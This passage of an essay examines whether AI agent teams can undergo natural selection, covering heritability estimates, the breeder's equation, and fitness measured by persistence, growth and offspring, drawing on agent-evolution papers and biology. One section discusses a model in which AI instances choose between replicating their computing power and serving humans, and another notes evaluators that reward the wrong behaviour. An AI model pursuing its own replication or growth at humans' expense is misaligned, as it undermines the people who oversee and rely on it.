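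The best agent on SWE-bench Verified drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with nine for its rival. In a separate test, the researchers planted faults in agents' frameworks. Agents with a healthy partner took 1.4 rounds on average to repair themselves, while agents working alone took five. These results are good evidence that agents improve faster when they share experience, but they aren't evidence for selection among groups, because no group competed with another as a group.

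The designers could make the groups reproduce by storing each pair as a unit, scoring its joint work and creating new pairs from those that scored best. The archive would then contain parent and offspring pairs, and some pairs could leave more offspring pairs than others.

### Evolving Agent Teams

The other system does use real teams. In *Evolving Agent Teams*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) had agents write faster *kernels*, small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. A supervisor, also an AI agent, watches a team, works out why progress has stalled and designs the next team. It can change the roles, how the agents coordinate and how they record what they learn. A permanent file system keeps the code, the notes and the history of earlier teams.

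On the main task, the supervisor used more than 100 team configurations. The first was a single agent, which kept abandoning a difficult method for an easier one. The supervisor added an agent called the Disciplinarian to block any change that switched to the easier method. The supervisor later split the work between an agent that debugged one component and another that improved the rest, and the kernel's speed score rose by 44 per cent.

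The file system links the teams, but not in a simple chain from parent to offspring. The fourth team recommended a useful technique in its report, but the next three teams ignored it because it was missing from the shared notes. The supervisor then gave the eighth team an agent to bring earlier findings together. The ninth team used the technique, so it drew on the work of both the fourth and eighth teams.

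One could still call each version the offspring of the one before, since it is a new team and earlier teams influenced it, though the supervisor is mainly responsible for its design. Even so, the teams do not differ in reproduction as Lewontin's conditions require. Each version replaces the last, so a run never has more than one team at a time, and every version except the final one has exactly one successor. A good team therefore cannot leave more offspring than a bad one.

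It is more natural to treat the supervisor, the files and the changing set of agents as one long-lived collective that reorganises itself. In a task that involved running a large language model on a Mac, the supervisor enlarged the team from one agent to three, reduced it to two and redivided the roles six times. These changes are growth, shrinkage and redesign rather than reproduction. Cao and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and write that their approach "employs no population and no crossover", crossover being the mixing of two parents' designs. They ran each main task twice, but neither run descended from the other.

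The approach worked well for improving one team's work. With an extended budget, the final kernel for the main task was on average 1.21 times as fast as an expert-written one, and faster on 36 of 47 workloads. With equal budgets, the evolving team's kernel ran at 0.74 times the expert kernel's speed and a single agent's at 0.51 times.

A fixed team with four roles also did worse than the evolving team, though how much worse is unclear. Cao and colleagues put the fixed team's result at 55 per cent of the expert kernel's speed in their introduction but at 31 per cent in their detailed comparison, and they ran that team only once. The evolving team's advantage over a single agent varied by task. In a second run of the Mac task, both started from an already improved program. After each had spent $200, the evolving team had made the program 1.056 times as fast and the single agent had made it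 1.047 times as fast.

A small change would make these teams reproduce. When progress stalled, the supervisor could copy the current team twice, alter each copy differently and run both on the same problem. It could then make further copies of whichever did better. Each new team would have one parent team, and some teams would leave more offspring than others.

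## Do offspring teams resemble their parents?

If the supervisor in Cao and colleagues' system copied its better teams more often, the next generation would improve only if the offspring inherited whatever made their parents good. Likewise, breeding from the heaviest cows gives heavier calves only if weight runs in families.

### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the result of selection with a short formula, the *breeder's equation*:

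*R* = *h*²*S*

*S*, the selection differential, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of all possible parents. *R*, the response, is the average of the offspring minus that same average of all possible parents. *h*² is the heritability, the share of the parents' advantage that passes to their offspring. The square is part of the symbol, so nothing needs squaring. One way to estimate heritability is to plot offspring against parents and measure the slope of the best-fitting line.

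Suppose four AI teams each produce one offspring team, with these scores on a test:

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Team 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's score | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Offspring's score | 52 | 54 | 56 | 58 |

Offspring score 2 points higher for every 10 extra points their parent scored, so the slope is 0.2. Both generations average 55. If an operator copies only the teams that scored 60 and 70, the chosen parents average 65, 10 points above the mean. Their offspring average 57, a gain of 2 points, as the equation predicts (0.2 × 10).

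With a slope of zero, every generation of offspring would average 55 whichever parents the operator chose, so the operator would benefit from the good teams only while they ran. With a slope of 0.2, ten rounds of equally strong selection would add 20 points, provided that new differences between teams kept appearing.

The closest measurement of how much offspring resemble their parents comes from single agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code and an archive keeps the working versions. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) used the system's public logs to calculate a slope of 0.65 between the scores of parents and offspring. With that slope, parents 10 points above the mean would have offspring 6.5 points above it on average. The system scored each agent only once, and luck in the parents' scores tends to flatten the slope,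 so the real resemblance may be stronger. But these agents work alone, and a team's score also depends on how its agents work together.

### Can a group be more heritable than its members?

*Trait heritability in major transitions* (Herron, Zamani-Dahaj and Ratcliff, 2018) shows, using a mathematical model and computer simulations, that groups often inherit traits more reliably than their members do. Some biologists had thought that groups would inherit traits much less reliably, which would make it hard for selection to shape them.

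In their model, cells form colonies, and many genetically identical colonies make up a clone. A cell's size can differ from the average because of its clone, because of conditions in its colony, or by chance in that one cell. If *A*, *B* and *C* are the amounts of variation from these three sources, only *A* is inherited, and

heritability of cell size = *A* / (*A* + *B* + *C*)

heritability of average cell size in a colony = *A* / (*A* + *B*)

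*C* drops out of the second line because averaging over the colony cancels chance differences between cells. If *A* is 30, *B* is 10 and *C* is 60, heritability is 0.30 for cells and 0.75 for colonies. Colony heritability is never lower than cell heritability, and the two are equal only if all the cells in each colony are alike. This result requires clonal colonies with a fixed number of cells, and a colony trait that is a simple sum or average of the cells' traits.

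The simulations relaxed some of these conditions. Random variation between cells lowered heritability at both levels, but more for cells than for colonies, and large colonies gained most from averaging over their cells. Differences in surroundings had the opposite effect. A colony near the surface of a pond gets more light, so all its cells grow larger together, and averaging over them removes none of that difference.

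Heritability also depended on the type of trait. Colony volume and diameter were always at least as heritable as cell size. Swimming speed and the chance of surviving a predator usually were too, but could be less heritable when surroundings varied a lot. Variation in the number of cells reduced heritability more. When the standard deviation of cell number was a quarter of the average, colony size was only about 55 per cent as heritable as cell size.

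An AI team whose score adds up the work of 20 similar agents should benefit from the same averaging, because one agent's bad luck hardly changes the total. A team in which everyone follows one planner should benefit less, because a mistake in the plan affects all the agents together, much as poor light affects a whole colony. Giving teams different tasks or letting team size vary at random would also lower heritability.

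Herron and colleagues' colonies are clonal, like snowflake yeast clusters that have passed through a single-cell bottleneck. A team of planners, coders and checkers is more like a community of several species. *Simulations reveal challenges to artificial community selection and possible strategies for success* points out that such communities need something to keep offspring similar to their parents, such as a stable ratio between the species. If an operator copies a team's full configuration, the ratio of planners to checkers stays exactly the same, but it may change if the operator recruits agents from a migrant pool.

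### What a team can pass on

A team can pass on the weights of its model, which are the numbers the model learned in training. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) tested 318 features of agents' behaviour and found 79 that stayed stable across different kinds of task and distinguished one model from another. An offspring team that runs on its parent's model should therefore behave like its parent in many ways.

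Those habits may still contribute nothing to heritability. Genes give nearly everyone ten fingers, but most differences in finger number come from accidents, so its heritability is low. Likewise, a model that every team shares makes offspring resemble their parents, but it makes unrelated teams just as similar. If the model adds 20 points to every team's score, the average rises by 20 and the slope stays the same. The model would become a heritable difference if different lineages ran on different models.

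Agents that share a model can differ very little. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) compared how people and models reason about other minds, and fitted quantities to their behaviour. These quantities hardly varied among agents with the same model and a fixed prompt, but varied a good deal among people. Sharing a model is also normal practice. According to *The View from Nowhere* (2026), evolutionary coding agents change the software around a model and leave its weights fixed.

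Instructions are therefore a more likely source of heritable differences. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) followed populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds as their prompts evolved. Average accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.94 in the condition based on accuracy. In the condition based on tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), average accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.10. Agents in the same run became so alike through descent that the researchers treated each run as a single data point. This is good evidence that prompts can pass traits from one generation to the next, though again the agents were not teams.

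Offspring teams can inherit role structure as a block. *EvoMAS* (2026) describes a system that breeds team designs. When it combines two parents, the offspring inherits its whole communication pattern from one parent and its agents' prompts, models and tools from both. When it alters a single parent, it changes only one type of component. Both rules should help offspring resemble their parents.

A team's coordination rules may be more specific to it than its agents' skills are. In *EvoTeam* (2026), another system that revises teams after they have worked, interaction rules stay with one team, while agents take their skills with them to other teams. The shared skills make teams more alike, but their separate rules keep them distinct. Similarly, notes that only one lineage can read may preserve its differences, but a file system open to every team, like the one in Evolving Agent Teams, gives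 no lineage anything of its own.

These channels also depend on one another. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that a change helpful to one lineage may rely on roles or interfaces that another lacks. A rule that the checker must approve every change is useless in a team with no checker. Copying one successful rule may therefore pass on much less of a team's advantage than copying the whole team.

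### What breaks the resemblance

Even an exact copy may score differently from its parent, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, ran single agents on four scientific tasks in 432 configurations. About 54 per cent of the variation in scores among genuine attempts was between repeated runs of the same configuration.

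That figure limits how much resemblance a simple comparison could find. Suppose the other 46 per cent came entirely from the configuration and every offspring was a perfect copy. If an experimenter ran each parent and each offspring once, the expected slope would be 0.46. Averaging five runs of each would raise it to about 0.81, which is 0.46/(0.46 + 0.54/5). Teams that differed less than these deliberately varied configurations would have a lower slope, since the same noise would make up more of the variation.

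Small accidental changes to instructions can also affect scores. Rong He changed only the whitespace in two small models' instructions, and one model's scores changed by −0.4 to +1.7 points and the other's by −1.7 to +4.2. An offspring team with one reworded instruction could therefore differ from its parent for reasons unrelated to the instruction's meaning.

A team can lose an inherited advantage when its mix of tasks changes, even if the team itself stays the same. Meta-Team, a system in which agents revise their own team after each task, improved a team on office tasks that involved about 96,000 tokens of text. *Evolve as a Team* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revised team did better than both a single agent and the original team at lengths from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens, but lost its lead at 8,000. If parents worked on long tasks and their offspring on short ones, the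 parents' scores would predict the offspring's scores poorly.

A model update can also break the resemblance if instructions that suited the old model work badly with the new one, so that good parents no longer have good offspring. If the new model simply adds 10 points to every offspring team, the slope is unchanged. The behavioural differences between models make such mismatches likely, but they don't show how large the effect would be.

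### Three runs of Meta-Team

Meta-Team might seem to provide direct evidence of team heritability. After each task, its agents discuss what went wrong and revise their own instructions, their notes on one another's strengths, and the team's membership and shared rules. The underlying model stays the same. After about 20 tasks, the researchers freeze the team and test it on new tasks.

Hao and colleagues ran this whole process three times from the same starting team on each of three tests. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation, a measure of spread.

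| Test | Original team | Team after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 42.7 ± 1.8 | 53.1 ± 1.6 |
| Open-ended research | 49.3 ± 2.1 | 53.7 ± 1.5 |
| Use of simulated apps | 43.8 ± 1.9 | 46.9 ± 2.4 |

The runs ended close together, so the improvement is repeatable. The original team's results varied about as much even though that team never changed, so most of the variation between revised teams could be testing noise.

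The small spread among the three revised teams on a test does not measure heritability, because all three began as the same team, and a line relating offspring to parents needs more than one parent. Suppose the researchers had started from four teams with scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70 and revised each of them three times. If all 12 revised teams had scored close to 75, the process would have been highly repeatable and heritability would have been zero. If each had instead scored about 10 points above its parent, the process would have been just as repeatable, but heritability would have been 1.

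In other tests, the team's score fell most without changes to the agents' own instructions, by 5.4 points on software repair and 7.9 on research. It fell by 2.0 and 3.7 points without changes to membership and shared rules, and by 3.2 and 1.4 points without the notes on teammates. The smaller losses are within the noise. The larger ones suggest that a copy that kept the shared rules but not the agents' revised instructions would lose much of what the team had learned.

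### Improvements that offspring inherit

Copying a revised Meta-Team team would pass on improvements the team made while working. Biologists call this inheritance *Lamarckian*, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. It differs from Darwinian selection, in which inherited variants stay the same and the better ones become more common.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare the two in a mathematical model. Individuals choose between two actions, and conditions shared by everyone determine which one succeeds in each generation. Those that choose wrongly leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if it divides its members between the actions in proportion to how often each succeeds. In the main example, one action's chance of success jumps from 40 to 60 per cent. One individual in 10,000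 belongs to a lineage already suited to the new conditions, and the rest belong to a lineage suited to the old ones.

Under Darwinian evolution, the population adapts only as the well-adapted lineage outgrows the other. The growth that the population loses through poor adaptation takes an average of 145 generations to fall to 1 per cent of its starting level. Under Lamarckian evolution, the poorly adapted lineage also learns, closing a tenth of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour in each generation, and the time falls to 22 generations. In what Lo and Zhao call *agent-directed* evolution, individuals also try out changed versions of their behaviour before they learn. If they try one variant per generation, which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half, the time falls to 6.2 generations. If they try ten and keep the best, it falls to 3.9.

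The exact figures depend on the learning rate and other values Lo and Zhao chose, but the example shows how learning and selection can interfere with each other. Suppose each offspring team starts at its parent's level and closes a tenth of the distance to a perfect score of 100. Parents at 40, 50, 60 and 70 then have offspring at 46, 55, 64 and 73. The average rises from 55 to 59.5 without any selection. The slope is 0.9, so heritability is high, but the gap between the best and worst teams shrinks from 30 points to 27. After ten generations it would be about 10 points. Selection would then have less effect because the best parents would be only slightly above the mean, which makes *S* small.

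Slow learning can delay adaptation. In Lo and Zhao's example, if learning closed less than about 8 per cent of the gap per generation, the population would adapt more slowly in the long run than under selection alone. This is because the learners would become too similar to the well-adapted lineage for selection to finish replacing them.

Some AI systems deliberately spread lessons between lineages. In *EVOCHAMBER* (2026), when a team fails, its members discuss why, and the system writes the lesson into every agent whose ability at that kind of task is below the median. This should help the weaker agents, but it also reduces the differences that selection could act on. The system partly offsets this by cloning strong agents with altered personas, which creates new differences.

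A rising score could be due to learning or selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine usually shows one of an agent's failures to a model, which then proposes a change to the agent's code. Rong He found that 12 of 145 such changes fixed the failure the model saw, compared with 16.4 expected if it made no difference which failure was shown. In He's simulations, selection among changes that were useless on average produced a median best score of 0.51, compared with 0.50 for the real system. Selection among inherited variants is therefore enough to explain the improvement, although learning may also have contributed. In a separate experiment, one small model did learn from its failures. It fixed a failure 20 percentage points more often after seeing that failure than after seeing a similar one.

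Learning also depends on rewarding the right behaviour. If an evaluator in Lo and Zhao's model rewards the wrong behaviour, individuals that learn from it settle on that behaviour, and trying more variants only gets them there sooner. Selection eventually corrects the population, because it depends on how many offspring individuals actually leave. AI teams would lose this safeguard if operators used the same faulty score to decide which teams to copy.

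### How to measure heritability in teams

An experiment could begin by scoring 100 parent teams several times each on the same set of tasks. The teams would run on the same model but differ in their instructions, roles and rules. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes a statistic, the intraclass correlation, that separates differences between tasks from an agent's inconsistency on a single task. A similar calculation could separate real differences between teams from luck.

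Each parent would then produce the same number of offspring, whatever its score. Otherwise, a parent with more descendants would have more chances of an outstanding one. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) followed lineages of training algorithms that AI agents had designed. In 26 of 50 pairs of parents, the lower-scoring parent had the higher-scoring best descendant. This may not mean that heredity was very weak, because the comparison used each parent's best descendant rather than the average of its descendants.

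The offspring would run on the same version of the model and face the same tasks, without access to files from other lineages. Biologists call this setup a *common garden*. The slope of a regression of offspring scores on parent scores would then estimate heritability. With 100 parent-offspring pairs and equal spread in both generations, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.1 if the true slope were 0.2, so even this experiment could barely distinguish that slope from zero.

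Two comparison groups would help interpret the slope. Exact copies of the parents would show how much resemblance the noise allows, and new teams built without parents would show whether descent helps at all. *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (Li, 2026) makes the second comparison for a language model that searches for scientific equations. Proposals based on selected parents solved 16 of 75 cases, and fresh proposals without parents also solved 16, so the offspring in an evolutionary procedure may not inherit anything useful.

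To find out which channel carries a trait, researchers could combine the rules of several teams with the agents of several others. *Machine Zygote* (2026) used a similar design for simulated agents with two parents, crossing four mothers with four fathers and producing 40 offspring from each pair. Parentage accounted for roughly 36 to 53 per cent of the variation in five traits, including speed. According to the paper, this share is not *h*², partly because particular combinations of parents had effects of their own.

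The last step would be to select the best teams and check whether the next generation improves by *h*²*S*. In *Simulating selection and evolution at the community level using common garden data*, Shuster, Keith and Whitham (2022) used this approach to test whether heritability could predict how whole communities of insects and other arthropods on trees respond to selection.

The cost would be moderate. On a test of web research, Hao and colleagues spent about $28 to revise one team and $75 to score it three times on every question. At those prices, revising 100 offspring teams and scoring all 200 parents and offspring would cost about $18,000. No published study appears to have run this experiment on AI agent teams, so their heritability remains unknown.

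## Can a collective that rarely reproduces have fitness?

We cannot measure heritability in collectives that leave no offspring, and many AI teams may leave none. A company might run one customer-service team for years, replacing its agents and adding computing power, without ever starting a second team. If fitness is the number of offspring teams, that team's fitness is zero, the same as that of a team the company shut down after a week. Some biologists and philosophers would call the lasting team fitter, either because it survived or because it grew.

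### Persistence and expansion

In the 1970s, the biologist Leigh Van Valen argued that growth should count toward fitness. In *Energy and Evolution*, he defined fitness by the energy that living things get from their food. He called the part they use for growth and reproduction *expansive energy*, and proposed as a law that natural selection maximises it. Energy that a plant puts into new branches therefore counts alongside energy it puts into seeds. Van Valen called this growth of persisting units a component of fitness that biologists had overlooked. In *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy*, he added that biologists count offspring mostly for historical reasons and that doing so has serious disadvantages.

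Biologists still disagree about how energy relates to fitness. *Energetics and evolutionary fitness* (Vermeij, Grosberg and Roopnarine, 2025) describes one school that defines fitness as the energetic equivalent of the surviving offspring in each generation, which again makes fitness depend on offspring.

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard prefers to measure fitness by persistence. Bouchard's main example, as Papale recounts in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (2020), is the quaking aspen. Besides making seeds, an aspen can spread into a grove of trunks on a single root system, and Bouchard regards the whole grove as one large tree. Some groves live for thousands of years, and the largest probably covers more than 100 acres. Counting seedlings would miss most of this success. Bouchard instead asks how long a lineage lasts, whether it persists through reproduction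 or as a single long-lived individual.

Bouchard also applies this reasoning to insect colonies and ecosystems. Bouchard argues in *Ecosystem Evolution is About Variation and Persistence, not Populations and Reproduction* that models built on populations and reproduction cannot fully accommodate ecosystems. One difficulty is that an ecosystem can keep working while its species change. Arthur (2026) gives the example of the modern nitrogen cycle in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*. The cycle has lasted about 2.7 billion years, although different species now carry out its steps.

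The biologist W. Ford Doolittle goes further and argues that selection requires neither competition nor reproduction. In a shrinking population of things that do neither, traits that help survival become more common among the survivors. Doolittle is defending the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life and its surroundings regulate conditions on Earth. Dawkins and Gould had objected that Gaia could not have evolved, because there is only one Earth and it has no daughter planets. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, distinguish Doolittle's selection by survival from *sequential selection*, in which one system reorganises after each breakdown until it reaches an arrangement that lasts.

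### Two hundred teams that only survive

Suppose a company starts with 100 durable AI teams, which each have a 0.95 probability of surviving a given month, and 100 fragile teams, which each have a 0.80 probability. No team reproduces. After a year, about 54 durable teams (100 × 0.95¹²) and 7 fragile teams (100 × 0.80¹²) remain, so the durable type's share has risen from 50 to 89 per cent.

Survival alone produced this large change in the population. But every remaining team was there at the start, no new type has appeared, and 139 of the 200 teams are gone. After ten years, the company could expect to have 0.2 durable teams left.

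In 1989 Van Valen described a natural process of this sort, the weathering of granite. The feldspar and mica turn to clay, while the quartz grains survive and end up on beaches. Okasha calls this weak selection and finds it uninteresting because it does not lead to adaptations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of "adaptation". One is a trait that some individuals already had and that selection made common, such as the dark colour of peppered moths. The other is a trait that selection changed step by step until it was outside the original range, such as the beaks of Darwin's finches. Selection among the 200 teams can make an existing trait more common, but it is hard to see how it could move a trait beyond its original range.

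Godfrey-Smith explains why by distinguishing two things selection can account for. A *distribution explanation* accounts for how common a trait is, and an *origin explanation* accounts for how a complex trait came to exist. Selection helps complex traits arise by making a good variant common, so that the next improvement has many more individuals in which to occur. A population that only shrinks does not get this benefit.

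The loss can be large. Suppose a useful change happens by chance once in every 1,000 months of a team's running time. The 100 durable teams will run for about 2,000 months in total, so about two of them will ever get a useful change. The chance that at least one of the teams gets two is about 4 per cent, if the first change does little to lengthen its life. If copies of the first improved team filled the company's 100 places instead, the second change would arrive after about ten months on average.

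A defender of persistence can point to the condition about the first change. If that change raised a team's monthly chance of survival to 0.995, the team would last 200 months on average and have about a 17 per cent chance of a second change. Teams that last longer have more time to find further ways of lasting. Improvement among survivors is therefore possible, but it is still slow and depends on a few lucky teams.

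### Can survivors build adaptations?

Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, accepts that complex adaptations are nearly impossible among things that only survive, but denies that reproduction introduces a different process. Bourrat simulated 5,000 individuals, each with a random chance of surviving a time step, from 0 to 99 per cent. They soon died out, but adding one individual whose offspring could not themselves reproduce delayed extinction to about step 700.

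In the next version, up to a fifth of an individual's offspring inherited some ability to reproduce. The population shrank at first but recovered to full size by about step 100. Individuals with the best survival rate still levelled off at around 5 per cent of the population, because offspring got their survival rates at random. When offspring inherited their parent's rate, the best survivors quickly took over.

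In longer runs, mutations could also change how reliably parents passed on the ability to reproduce, and reliability rose until it was nearly perfect. Bourrat concludes that heredity can be a product of selection as well as a condition for it. But these runs started with individuals that could already reproduce a little, so they are better evidence of how reproduction could improve than of how it began.

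Papale thinks Bourrat overstates the importance of reproduction, because a population can replace its losses in other ways. In Papale's revision of Lewontin's conditions, minimal natural selection requires variation that affects fitness. It also requires *memory*, a correlation between the mix of types at one time and the mix at an earlier time. Building adaptations also requires *regeneration*, the population's capacity to maintain or increase its size by any process that makes new individuals. The 200 teams have variation and memory but no regeneration.

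Papale illustrates regeneration without parents with an example from the philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau, whose *Populations without Reproduction* separates the making of new individuals from inheritance. A machine synthesises bacteria, records which types do well, and uses the records to decide what to synthesise next. Improvements can accumulate even though no bacterium has a parent. An operator could treat AI teams the same way by keeping statistics on which rules worked and using those statistics to build each new batch of teams.

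A critic could object that the teams do have parents and the records just don't show them. If Team A's results lead the operator to build another team like it, Team A is a formal parent in Godfrey-Smith's sense. This objection is convincing when each new team is modeled on one or two old ones, but much less so when the operator combines results from hundreds of teams. In that case, Papale's conditions describe the population better than a count of offspring teams would.

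Neto and Doolittle (2022) give a different answer in *A Chemostat Model for Evolution by Persistence*. A chemostat is a vessel of bacteria into which fresh broth flows while old broth drains out, taking some cells with it. Their model vessel holds a billion cells. Each cell and all its descendants form a *subclone*, which can gain cells, lose cells or die out, but cannot reproduce. Eventually one subclone fills the vessel, but adaptation continues within it while the others die out, so by then its cells may have acquired many useful mutations.

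Subclones can also last for reasons other than fast growth. Some bacteria can cling to the vessel's wall and keep reseeding the broth, so a subclone with this ability may outlast others whose cells divide faster. Neto and Doolittle argue that such traits explain a subclone's survival in their own right, whichever mutations produced them. They compare this to explaining the First World War by Europe's armed alliances rather than one assassin's aim.

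An explanation at the higher level can be useful. But the cells in the chemostat reproduce throughout, so the model does not show that adaptation can occur without any reproduction. Papale makes a similar criticism of Bouchard's aspen example, because a grove grows through the reproduction of its trunks.

Arthur tries to do without reproduction at either level, using the example of a combination lock with 23 wheels of letters. Spinning every wheel once a second, a person would need about 10²⁵ years to hit on a given phrase. If each wheel stops when it reaches the right letter, ten minutes should be enough, even though there is only one lock and it has no offspring. Adding locks helps much less than stopping the wheels. A billion locks making a billion random spins each could be expected to find a phrase of only 12 letters.

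Arthur calls this *cumulative selection* and gives three conditions for it. A thing's features must vary randomly, some of its states must last longer than others, and change must be slow enough that gains are not lost as fast as they come. Arthur presents Lewontin's conditions as a special case of these. Weathering granite does not qualify, because the grains never produce new variation.

A single AI team could qualify. An operator who makes random changes to the team's rules and keeps the ones that work does much the same as the person with the lock. This is the best answer to the claim that a lone collective cannot adapt, but it depends on something that makes good changes last. In the lock example, the wheels stop by assumption. In a team, a test or an operator has to preserve the good changes, and a bad change may shut the team down before anyone can undo it. Arthur acknowledges that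 the conditions assume the entity does not go extinct.

### Survival and births together

When teams can both last and reproduce, a simple measure of fitness adds the two:

fitness = probability of surviving the month + average births per month

A birth here is a new team of the same type that is still running at the end of the month. Suppose the durable teams in the earlier example now rarely start new teams, while the fragile ones often do.

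| | Durable teams | Fragile teams |
|---|---|---|
| Survival per month | **0.95** | 0.80 |
| Births per month | 0.02 | **0.25** |
| Fitness | 0.97 | **1.05** |
| Teams after a year, starting from 100 | 69 | **180** |

The durable type's share now falls from 50 to 28 per cent, even though a durable team still lasts four times as long on average (20 months against five). If durable teams had no births, fragile teams would need to average more than 0.15 births a month each, or about one new team every seven months, to overtake them. Ranking teams by persistence alone is therefore safe only when births are very rare or equally common in every type.

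The sum also counts a new team the same as an established one. If new teams often closed in their second month, each birth would need a lower weight, like the weights in Gardner's method.

### When growth is fitness

A team can also grow without founding other teams, by gaining agents, computing power or tasks. Whether this growth counts as fitness or only as size depends on what it leads to. Suppose two teams start with ten agents each. One gets 20 more for a busy season and will lose them afterwards. The other reinvests what it earns and grows by 10 per cent a month, which gives it 31 agents after a year. The teams are then almost the same size, but only the second can keep growing in the same way.

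Tasks won are a less direct measure of fitness than computing power. Van Valen used the term *surrogate resources* for things that organisms acquire to get more energy. Tasks won are surrogate resources in this sense if they bring a team more computing power. If a team's computing budget is fixed, it could win every task it attempts and never expand.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models compounding growth. It defines an AI instance as a fixed amount of computing power, so population size measures computing power, not the number of deployed models. A lineage consists of instances that share an inherited policy, such as those of one model family. In each generation, an instance either puts all its resources into replicating or gives up some of them to serve humans. Sometimes a failure of shared software or hardware hits the whole lineage, and humans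 may then restore the instances that helped them.

Selection in this model favours the lineage with the highest long-run growth rate:

growth rate = *p* log *g*₁ + (1 − *p*) log *g*₂

Here *p* is the probability of a failure, and the lineage multiplies by *g*₁ in a generation with a failure and by *g*₂ in a normal one.

For example, suppose failures occur in one in ten generations. In a normal generation, an instance that only replicates leaves two instances, and one that serves humans leaves 1.6. After a failure, humans restore every instance that served them and no others.

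| Share of instances serving humans | Normal generation | Generation with a failure | Simple average | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 2.0 | × 0 | **1.80** | 0 |
| Half | × 1.8 | × 0.5 | 1.67 | **1.58** |
| All | × 1.6 | × 1.0 | 1.54 | 1.53 |

The lineage that only replicates has the best average, but the first failure wipes it out, and the chance of at least one failure in 20 generations is 88 per cent. The mixed lineage does best in the long run. Van Valen's rule is that selection maximises the expected amount of expansive energy at a given time scale. If computing power stands in for energy and the time scale is one generation, the rule would wrongly favour the lineage that only replicates.

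Mixing helps only because the instances act independently. Lo and Zhao show that it would bring no advantage if all the instances in a lineage shared one random choice each generation. A large AI team whose agents all follow one plan may therefore be less secure than its size suggests.

Growth counts as fitness in this model because new instances inherit the policy that produced them and go on to produce more. Lo and Zhao assume this inheritance, but an observer of real teams would have to check for it, for example by asking whether the added agents work under the same rules that led to their being added and whether those rules keep bringing in more agents.

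### A team that lasts but founds nothing

Suppose a team starts the year with six agents. By the end of the year its operator has retired four of them, made one copy of each of the other two, and added five newly written agents. The team has nine agents and has founded no other team.

| Measure | Result for the year |
|---|---|
| Second-kind fitness: offspring teams | 0 |
| First-kind fitness: copies per original agent | 2/6, or 0.33 |
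| Persistence | The team survived |
| Growth in agents | 9/6, or 1.5 |

The zero means that the team's way of organising work has not spread to other teams, although the team may be doing very well. The 0.33 describes the original agents, whose lineages have shrunk from six running agents to four, including the two originals that remain. The growth of 1.5 describes the team and comes mostly from agents with no ancestors in it. That growth counts as fitness if the team gained the new agents because of how it is organised and can gain more the same way, but not if the operator simply had money left in the budget.

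Persistence is the natural measure for such a team, but an observer has to decide what must persist. Arthur treats a clade (an ancestral species and all its descendants) as the same clade however fast it changes. Under that rule, an AI team could count as surviving if it kept its name after everything else about it had changed. Doolittle and a colleague's slogan "it's the song, not the singer" is a better guide. It means that a pattern can persist while its performers change. In an AI team, the song would be its roles and rules. They survived the year if the new agents took over the old roles, but not if the operator redesigned the roles each month, as the supervisor in Evolving Agent Teams kept doing. To credit the roles and rules with the team's survival, an observer would also need to compare the team with others that faced similar conditions under different rules.

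## How should fitness be counted when agents belong to several teams?

The team that ended the year with nine agents was easy to score because none of them worked for another team. But operators can also share agents between teams. One checking agent can review code for two teams, and several teams can take turns using the same planner.

Both measures of fitness rest on the assumption that each member belongs to one collective at a time. The team averages in the first measure add up to the right figure for the whole population only if every agent belongs to exactly one team. The second measure depends on lines of descent between teams, which are harder to trace when teams share agents. Bourrat starts from the same assumption when arguing that the two measures agree, since he takes the status of the collectives as "unquestioned".

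Godfrey-Smith's formal requirement for first-kind selection is that "is in the same group as" must be an equivalence relation. This means that every member is in a group with itself, that if A is with B then B is with A, and that if A is with B and B is with C then A is with C. A shared checker breaks the last condition, because it works with the planners of both teams while the planners never work with each other. The Price equation also needs groups that don't overlap when biologists use it to separate selection within groups from selection between them. Anyone who applies it to overlapping groups has to treat them as if they were separate.

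### Dividing the credit

Suppose a checker does 75 per cent of its work for one team and 25 per cent for another, and its operator makes four copies of it. If each team is credited with all four copies, the total is eight, although only four exist. If the copies are divided according to the work done for each team, the first team is credited with three and the second with one.

To see how this affects the first measure, suppose each team also has three agents of its own and the operator makes two copies of each.

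| | First team | Second team | Total copies counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, full credit | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Copies, shared credit | 9 | 7 | **16** |
| Average per member, full credit | 2.5 | 2.5 | |
| Average per member, shared credit | **2.4** | **2.15** | |

The operator made 16 copies in total. Full credit counts more than that and makes the two teams look equally good. Under shared credit, we have to divide the checker between the teams, as well as its copies, so the first team has 3.75 members and the second has 3.25. Dividing the first team's nine copies by four would understate its fitness.

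Sharing by work is simple, but someone has to decide what counts as work. If the checker does 30 short jobs for the first team and 10 jobs three times as long for the second, the split is 75 to 25 by jobs and 50 to 50 by time. The rule also assumes that work leads to copies at the same rate in every team. If the operator copied the checker solely because of one review for the second team, that team should get credit for all four copies.

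Multiple-membership models, which education researchers use for pupils who have attended more than one school, try to estimate what each team contributed. For AI agents, the simplest version would be:

expected copies = usual number + sum of (share of work in a team × that team's effect)

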